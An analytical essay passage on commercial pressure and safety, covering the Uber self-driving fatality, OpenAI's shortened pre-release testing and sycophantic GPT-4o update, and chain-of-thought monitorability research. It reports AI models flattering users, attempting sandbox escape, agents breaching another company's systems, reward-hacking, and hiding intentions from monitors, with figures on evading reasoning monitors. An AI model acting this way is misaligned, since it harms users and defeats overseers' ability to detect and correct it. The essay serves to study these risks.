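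The Board nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the Board recognised this but inexplicably treated the company's part as secondary. His criticism is fair as far as prevention goes, because a replacement operator would have had the same monotonous job and the same camera that nobody monitored.

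The Board does not assign legal blame, but the operator was also the one held responsible in the criminal case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to take the wheel while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet fixed to the dashboard.

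Uber told the Board that it had removed the second operator because the tablet made recording simple enough for one person and because the change allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the distance that a pair of drivers could log. The Board found that the remaining operator had more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or remind them to pay attention. It considered the decision especially significant because Uber's technical design had already weakened other protections.

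The second person's official job was to take notes, so Uber may not have thought of the role as a safeguard, but some of its staff did. Uber removed the second person despite employees' safety concerns, according to a New York Times report relayed by Fortune (2018). Days before the accident, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, emailed its leaders to complain about the safety drivers' behaviour and propose putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also warned of frequent accidents (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). Uber's competitor Cruise, owned by General Motors, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

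This decision comes closest to meeting all three conditions for attributing a missing safeguard to commercial pressure. Uber already had a safer arrangement in use, cut it back, and told investigators that this let it run more cars. The motive on record is faster testing. The Board gives no figure for any savings on wages, although a second operator roughly doubles the labour cost of each mile.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, suggested another explanation in a separate statement, that Uber had dropped the observer because the tests were going so well. He thought the company had become complacent about its automation, just as the operator had. Press reports from the time describe the tests much less favourably.

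### Milestones, comfort and a demonstration

Most of the evidence about pressure inside Uber comes from the New York Times, which cited company documents and unnamed people familiar with the programme. In March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona, while Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported about 5,600 miles in California. The comparison is rough because the roads differed. Autofile (2018), repeating the Times's reporting, describes mounting pressure to start a driverless service by the end of the year and to impress senior executives.

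One of those executives was Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, who had considered closing the unit. According to the Times passage that Boing Boing (2018) quotes, the unit's Arizona staff saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to take him on a ride without any human intervention. Business Insider dates the ride to April, a few weeks after the accident.

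A separate Business Insider investigation, summarised in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, found that managers had pressed engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration, which meant not letting it respond to everything it detected. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes one way Uber measured comfort, the miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. But harsh braking can also mean that the software is detecting hazards that aren't there, which any developer would want to track.

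The Board's findings mention no deadline, demonstration or preference for a smooth ride. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), but he did not say what Uber put ahead of safety. The evidence that comfort influenced the braking rules is therefore second-hand. It is consistent with Uber's explanation about false alarms, because the same delay would both reduce false alarms and make the ride smoother. Any commercial motive behind the perception software and the unwatched recordings is a guess.

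### Rasmussen's account of drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers an explanation of how organisations become unsafe without anyone choosing it. He describes work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, and both kinds of change tend to move the organisation towards the boundary where accidents happen.

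Backup protections can hide this movement. If a system has several, removing one usually has no visible effect because the others still work, and people in each part of the organisation assume that the rest is intact. A final mistake then sets off an accident that some other mistake would probably have caused later. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns had limited value because the pressures were constant. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people how to cope near it.

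The decision to use one operator fits this account well, because it increased testing while the braking software depended on an alert human. The operator's phone use and the supervisors' failure to watch recordings resemble the drift towards less effort, although streaming a television show is more deliberate than the small shortcuts Rasmussen had in mind.

Rasmussen's account fits other parts of the case less well. It mainly concerns protections that wear away, but Uber's three-year-old self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan to begin with, and the Board does not suggest that its software had ever been designed to account for people crossing mid-road. Inexperience explains those gaps at least as well as drift does. The danger was also visible to Miller, who described it in his email.

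The explanation based on commercial pressure is also hard to disprove after an accident, because almost any company that has one was also trying to save money or effort. Comparing companies is a better test. Cruise faced the same competition and still put two people in each car, so competition made Uber's choice more attractive but not unavoidable.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the accident, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. New cameras sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, set up a separate safety department, and let any employee ask for testing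 to stop over a safety concern.

Khosrowshahi told staff that the company had "screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. Business Insider later reported that some employees doubted the new rules had dealt with the unit's internal problems. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. The safer design had proved feasible, but at a much smaller scale than in Tempe, where Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators.

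### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

When the Board published its report in 2019, Waymo was the only company with a California permit to test cars with nobody inside, and it had not yet begun those tests. The California Department of Motor Vehicles has since allowed Waymo to operate driverless cars commercially. Waymo's remote staff do not watch each car continuously. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a query to a remote worker, who can answer or suggest a route while the software continues to drive.

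Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They cannot react within a split second, as Uber expected its operators to do, so Waymo's software has to handle emergencies alone. Waymo therefore doesn't rely on a bored human in the driver's seat, but it also has nobody there to correct the software's mistakes.

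Tesla has kept people in its cars for longer. In 2025 Tesla had a California permit only for testing with a driver, and it reported no autonomous test miles to the state that year. In its ride service there, human drivers supervised a driver-assistance system that California does not count as autonomous. In Austin, Texas, Tesla launched a service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. The two companies' records are hard to compare because California's reporting rules for autonomous tests do not cover miles driven with driver assistance.

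Ordinary drivers who use driver-assistance systems are now in much the same position as Uber's operator. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road safety regulator found that the cars' checks on drivers' attention might not prevent misuse. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

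Attention checks also interfere with something customers want. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company was close to letting drivers text while its system drove, and presented this as a major selling point.

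## Testing before release: shorter windows and the GPT-4o update

Uber's engineers needed real traffic to find out how their cars behaved, but developers of language models can learn much more before release because they can send a model the same kinds of requests that customers will send. Each week of testing delays income from the new model, and Leike calls this delay a time-to-deployment tax. Press reports and a former employee say that OpenAI rushed its testing, while the company cites its automated tools.

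### What the tests contain

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new version of ChatGPT's model went through at the time:

- Automated tests: fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Safety tests: questions that show whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answers people who ask about suicide or their health. The most capable models also face tests of whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
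- Red-teaming: staff and outsiders deliberately try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI does this for its most capable models and for risky new products.
- Spot checks: experienced employees talk to the model at length and judge whether its behaviour seems right. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- User trials: a small number of customers get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they use it.

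Extra computers can shorten the automated tests without any loss of information. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. About 200 runs give a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that common. Behaviour that appears once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs for the same chance. All these runs can happen at the same time, so a developer can test thoroughly by using more computing power instead of more time, though someone still has to read the suspicious runs and decide what they mean.

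Red-teaming is harder to speed up. Ten testers can try more ideas in a week than one can, but the best ideas often build on earlier discoveries, and ten testers who start on the same day will make many of the same early discoveries. Some problems also take time to develop. A chatbot that slowly encourages a lonely user to depend on it may look harmless in any single conversation, and a trial of a few days will not show what happens after two months.

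The last constraint is that developers can test the final version of a model only once they have finished making it. They can start testing earlier, but they often keep adjusting the model until shortly before release, and an adjustment can change behaviour that they have already tested.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and testing groups had recently been given only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies o3 as the model that testers had only days to examine, and adds that they complained of too little time and insufficient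 resources.

The best evidence that the lost time mattered comes from GPT-4. Testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to a source relayed by Windows Central. A team working the same way for one week would have missed them. But a later team may not have needed to work the same way, because it could start from the methods of GPT-4's testers, who were examining the most capable model yet and had to work out what to look for.

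OpenAI replied that it still gave priority to safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. This is a good answer for tests that consist of fixed questions, but a weaker one for red-teaming. It also does not address researchers' complaint in the same article that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. If they are right, OpenAI was testing less as well as faster. City AM also quotes a current tester who called the shorter schedule "reckless", but none of the testers gave their names, and outsiders cannot compare the old and new tests.

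The Financial Times's sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. This is somewhat plausible because six months of testing would now last more than three times as long as the typical lead on Epoch AI's index. Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts less caution when a lead shrinks. But OpenAI's automated tools improved over the same two years, so comparing two dates can't show how much competition or better tools shortened testing.

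OpenAI's earlier launch of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024 gives more direct evidence that a company set a release date before it had test results. Windows Central relays a report that the safety team had little time to test the model and that OpenAI had invited people to a launch party before the tests began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." Companies have to plan launches in advance, so an early invitation is damning only if the company would have gone ahead with the party even if the tests had gone badly.

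### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic faced that choice in February 2025. According to Infobae's retelling of a Bloomberg article, members of the company's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

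Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would have to respond to a bad result. Under its policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons needs stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous answers. If the company can't put these in place at once, it has to weaken the model or postpone it. Because the policy had already settled what level of risk justified a delay, the team only had to find out whether the model reached it.

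Amodei called the decision "painful", but its direct cost was probably small. Anthropic was projecting revenue of $2 billion a year that April, which is less than $40 million a week, and it kept earning money from its older models during the delay. The larger risk was that investors would lose confidence while he was closing the round. The model passed the tests, so the episode is not evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the model had failed. Some sceptics told Bloomberg that AI companies emphasise danger to make their products seem more powerful, and a story about a model that was nearly too dangerous to sell suits that purpose.

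Even so, it is a real counterexample to the idea that competition settles every release date. It also shows that the number of days is a poor measure of care:

| Model | Date | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Little time, with the launch party already planned |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Nearly a week of extra tests |
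| o3 | April 2025 | Days |

The week that earned Anthropic credit for caution was about as long as the testing period that OpenAI's testers thought reckless. But Anthropic's team spent that week on one question, in addition to any earlier tests, and held the release until it had the answer. For the 2026 models, the public evidence covers the general pace of launches but not how many days testing took.

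### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a faulty new version of GPT-4o, the model that by then ran ChatGPT, and later explained in unusual detail how it had passed the tests. The new version flattered users and encouraged them in harmful ways, by confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or urging them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many had started to ask it for personal advice.

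OpenAI had updated GPT-4o five times in the year since its launch, roughly once every ten weeks. At that rate, a six-month test of each version would still be running when the next two were ready. For each update, staff try many small changes to the training separately and combine the promising ones into a single model, which then goes through the release tests.

The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include measures of whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that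 each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted average of the main signal and user approval. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval counts for 15% of the score, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.645. If it counts for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 15% of the weight to user approval would pass when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter. For the same reason, test results from a nearly final model may not hold for the final one.

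The combined model did well in the automated tests, and the customers who tried it liked it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the user trial was poorly suited to reveal it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same standard the model had been newly trained to meet, so the model would probably win approval whether or not it deserved it.

Some of the experts who spot-checked the model noticed that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite favourable measurements. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

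The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also changed its rules for releases. Until then, only some tests could block a launch, mostly those concerned with malicious users. OpenAI had used tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) mainly to track long-term progress. It now promised to treat such faults, along with unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a release, even when staff could not measure them exactly and a user trial looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised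 to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

### A missing test or a commercial decision

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributes it to training that put too much weight on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It does not mention the experts' doubts, so anyone who read only this account would have thought that nobody had noticed the mistake. A fuller account, published three days later, showed that the company had considered a warning and overruled it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a technical outage.

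OpenAI could have kept the existing version of GPT-4o while staff worked out what felt wrong, which would clearly have been safer. It knew it had this option and rejected it, then went back to that version a few days later. OpenAI says it released the update because users liked the new model. Neither account mentions a deadline or a competitor.

That answer fits both explanations. User approval is evidence that a product is useful, but it also bodes well for revenue, since people who enjoy talking to a chatbot are more likely to keep using it. Someone could have made the same decision from the same figures whether they cared only about helping users or only about keeping them.

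There is a strong case that the main cause was the lack of a test for sycophancy. The experts' warning was vague, and a company that stopped every update someone found slightly odd would release very little. OpenAI says it had not realized how many people used ChatGPT for personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A test that measured sycophancy would have given the doubters data to weigh against the trial results.

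OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy was partly a matter of priorities. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI had not made any of this work part of its release process, though that process did include a measure of how much users liked the model. The company started to add sycophancy tests within days of the rollback, so the obstacle does not seem to have been technical.

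This evidence suggests that the update was mostly a failure of measurement, and that commercial pressure affected it indirectly, by influencing what the company measured and which of the two kinds of evidence it believed when they disagreed. But both accounts come from the company, and no outside investigator has questioned the people who made the decision, as the Board did after the accident in Tempe.

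The GPT-4o update also weakens the argument that safety work pays for itself. OpenAI used a method closely related to InstructGPT's training and got a worse model that customers in the trial still liked. Training on preferences has a negative alignment tax only when people can recognise a better answer, and they find it hard to tell when an answer is flattering them.

### A comparison of four companies

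A single episode may be exceptional, so it helps to compare companies. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) studies Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It uses "ethics suppression" to describe companies whose people and procedures for ethical review have little effect on decisions. It distinguishes this from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to improve its reputation. One mechanism it describes is that faster development leaves less time for safety checks.

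Frimpong read public documents, including company policies, executives' statements, press investigations and academic papers. He sorted the evidence under five headings: what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures had authority over decisions, how much competition the company faced, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened. He concludes that all four companies had visible structures with limited authority, and that competition worsened the conflict between review and release.

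The OpenAI update fits this description quite well, since the experts who did the spot checks could advise against a launch but not stop it. But the study is weak evidence about the effect of competition, mainly because Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics or governance. Every case therefore has both the supposed cause and some sign of the supposed effect. To learn whether competition weakens oversight, he would also have needed to study companies under less pressure, or the same companies before the pressure increased.

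Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, and he notes that Microsoft had a formal review process before the current rush to release AI products. This could be evidence that good procedures withstand competition, but he concludes that even mature procedures remain exposed to the same pressures. That is true, but it would be true of any company in the market, regardless of what happened to its oversight.

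His main evidence about Google also predates the present race, which OpenAI set off by launching ChatGPT in late 2022. He cites articles from 2019 to 2021 about Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its reorganisation of its ethics teams. These may show that Google disliked internal criticism, but they cannot show the effect of a competition that had hardly begun.

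Frimpong acknowledges that he coded the documents alone, that another researcher might have emphasised other events, and that public sources do not show what companies discussed in private. He offers the study as a framework for further research, not as a description of the whole industry. The Financial Times report is more informative on the narrower question of testing time, despite its anonymous sources, because it compares one company at two dates and gives a figure that others could check.

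### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

During three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

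Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. In an interview with the broadcaster NPR, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it is unsuitable for agents. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI learned about the fault from its users and could restore the old model within days, although it could not undo whatever advice people had already followed. Restoring the old model would not repair the damage if an agent broke into another company's computers. Robinson cited a case of this kind from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

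He wants AI companies to work more like airports or nuclear power stations, where several independent checks prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He told NPR that governments could make this kind of redundancy an expectation. That would also reduce the disadvantage a company faces if it alone pays for the extra checks.

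In OpenAI's reply, spokesperson Drew Pusateri did not dispute Robinson's description of the pace. He said the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and paused training or held models back when necessary. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Pusateri also said that OpenAI was strengthening the security of its test environments, monitoring models more closely in real time and working more with outside evaluators.

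Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, a former colleague of Robinson's, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in his newsletter, thezvi. Achiam agreed that safety engineering from other fields was not well enough established, and said that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. His admission is better evidence than criticism from a former employee because, as a current employee, he had less to gain from making it.

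Others disagreed about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws the developer already knows about, which speeds up the release without teaching anyone anything. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon replied that the approach had been a great success, and that if it had now shown further scaling to be too dangerous, it had served its purpose. The GPT-4o update is a borderline case under Brundage's distinction, because OpenAI learned something from releasing it but could have learned the same thing earlier from its own experts.

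Robinson's account has limits as evidence of commercial pressure. He was responsible for writing about the tests, not running them, though this gave him a broad view of many launches. He hired a public relations firm before he spoke out, though he says the decision was his own. The main limit is that he presents the problem as cultural. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing people who succeeded through "extreme confidence" and begin with "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. People can be overconfident without competitors, as in Landsberg's explanation of Uber's complacency. But competition would tend to reward confident companies that release earlier, and Robinson believes that stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside.

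He also doubts that longer testing would be enough. He argues that current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after release, and that a sufficiently capable model might break out of any sandbox its developers build, so safety would depend on the model behaving well when nobody was watching. On Ezra Klein's podcast he described this as a scientific problem that more money or effort would not solve by itself, because "we don't know how". Commercial pressure could explain why OpenAI lacks airport-style redundancy, since other industries know how to build it and do pay for it. It cannot explain why nobody has a method for making a model trustworthy when unobserved, though it may help to explain why companies keep building more capable models without one.

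## Reading a model's written reasoning

Robinson's doubts were about how a model behaves when nobody is watching, and one response is to watch more of what it does. A reasoning model works towards an answer in writing, in a text called a chain of thought. A monitor can read this text and flag a plan to cheat or cause damage, but only if models keep writing down their reasoning in words that people can follow. Several ways of making models cheaper or faster reduce how much they write.

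### Why models write down their plans

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains that a model's written reasoning is worth reading because the model cannot do hard tasks without it. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which handle text in tokens (words or parts of words) and pass each token once through a stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A model with 60 layers can therefore carry out only about 60 steps in a row before it writes the next token, and any longer calculation has to pass through the text. Models often reason in text on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to.

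The usual training method also leaves the written reasoning fairly candid. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer, regardless of the reasoning. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look innocent, and some models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

A harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring the chain of thought as an extra safeguard and warn that developers could lose this safeguard through ordinary design decisions.

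### How commercial choices threaten it

The simplest threat to this kind of oversight is pressure to shorten the reasoning. Reasoning tokens cost money and keep customers waiting, so developers have an incentive to train models to use fewer of them. Customers value lower token use. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, one customer praises the model for using up to 20% fewer tokens than others it had tested. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could teach a model to skip important steps.

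Larger models also threaten this form of oversight, because they do more computation for each token and so have more room to reason without writing anything. Developers build them because they are more capable, so any loss of readable reasoning is a side effect.

Some developers may also want a model's reasoning to look presentable. If customers can read it, an offensive remark is an embarrassment and perhaps a legal risk, and the obvious remedy is to penalise such remarks in training. Baker and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty at OpenAI. They found that a monitor caught cheating more effectively when it could read a model's reasoning than when it had access only to the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the text and often went on cheating. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as a reason for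 caution, though they think some training on the reasoning might make models safer.

The last threat is an architecture that lets a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers who deploy such a model should document the decision in its system card, the report on testing and risks released with the model.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

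To know whether a design decision has damaged monitorability, a developer has to measure it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. The study introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention: testers change something about a task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
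- Process: the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property: testers can reliably check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure and explains that the score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

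A monitor with a good score can still take a lot of work to use. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks, the monitor that scores 0.72 raises about 125 false alarms for each real case it catches. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when responding takes little effort, such as having the model try again. It is much less useful if a person has to investigate every alarm.

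OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models can be monitored fairly well. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Results varied between tests, and monitors did very badly on one that looked for reasoning about sycophancy, the fault OpenAI had failed to test for in GPT-4o.

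In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) reached a similarly favourable result at Google DeepMind. They had a language model judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Their method is meant to track the effects of design decisions, and they say it does not replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

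OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI cautiously concluded that training at that scale did not materially reduce it, but that much larger runs still might.

Such measurements can easily mislead, as a later correction shows. In intervention tests, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. At first it kept every problem on which the behaviour became more common with the change. But even if the change has no effect, the behaviour will appear more common on about half the problems by chance, and the monitor is then penalised for missing an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, fixed this by using 60% of the runs to select problems and the rest to score the monitor. An apparent drop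 in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise. They also released most of the tests and said that OpenAI would publish results in system cards as long as this kind of monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy.

### What the monitorability tax would cost

In the December study, OpenAI also examined what a developer would have to give up for a model that is easier to monitor. It pretrained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that did equally well on standard tests in those subjects.

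A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computation in total, and that extra computation is the monitorability tax. The developer could instead use the same computation to let the larger model reason for longer, which would make it more capable. Compared with that option, the tax is a small loss of capability.

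An example with invented prices shows the difference:

| | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 2,000 | $10 | 2 cents | 80% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 15,000 | $2 | 3 cents | 80% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3,000 | $10 | 3 cents | 83% |

A developer that switches from the first option to the second solves as many tasks as before but pays a 50% tax in money, or $10,000 a day at a million tasks a day. If it was already willing to spend three cents per task, the tax is instead three percentage points of performance. A company that competes on test scores would be strongly tempted by the third option, and would still gain some monitorability from the longer reasoning.

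The customer may also have to wait longer. If the small model in this example writes three times as fast as the large one, it still takes two and a half times as long to finish, so an answer that takes the large model 20 seconds takes the small one 50. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison but acknowledged that it could affect a developer's decision. The delay may not matter for a coding agent that works overnight, but in a conversation it would probably matter more than the extra cent.

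The study has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some differences may be due to chance, and it noted that the medium-sized model did not fit the trend. It also tested capability on the same kinds of task it used in training. A small model that matches a large one on competition mathematics may still do much worse on an unfamiliar request, which would make the true tax higher.

OpenAI also found a cheaper way to make a model easier to monitor. After the model answers, the developer can ask a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and read the new chain of thought. This helped most when the original reasoning was brief. Monitors gained more from the new chain of thought than from the model's answer to the follow-up question. The results are preliminary, but a developer could ask such questions only about suspicious cases, which would cost far less than longer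 reasoning on every request.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released nine months after the study, was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the corrected scoring method. Most of the difference came from shorter chains of thought, which more often omitted the evidence a monitor needed or were almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, and on several tests it largely closed. It remained on two tests where a change to the task had influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the change.

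Astra's monitorability compared especially poorly with Sol's at the medium setting, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter. A customer could therefore recover some of the lost monitorability by running Astra at a higher reasoning effort, though this costs more.

Astra is also much better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI measures this by asking a model to solve a problem while obeying an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Low scores are good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, an earlier study of 13 models, none succeeded in more than 15.4% of cases. Astra did far better, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, found a similar change:

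| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controls its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controls its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it can solve half the time without writing (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor catches from the reasoning, after instructions to avoid detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

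AISI cautions that its figure for mathematics may be too high if Astra met some of the problems in training.

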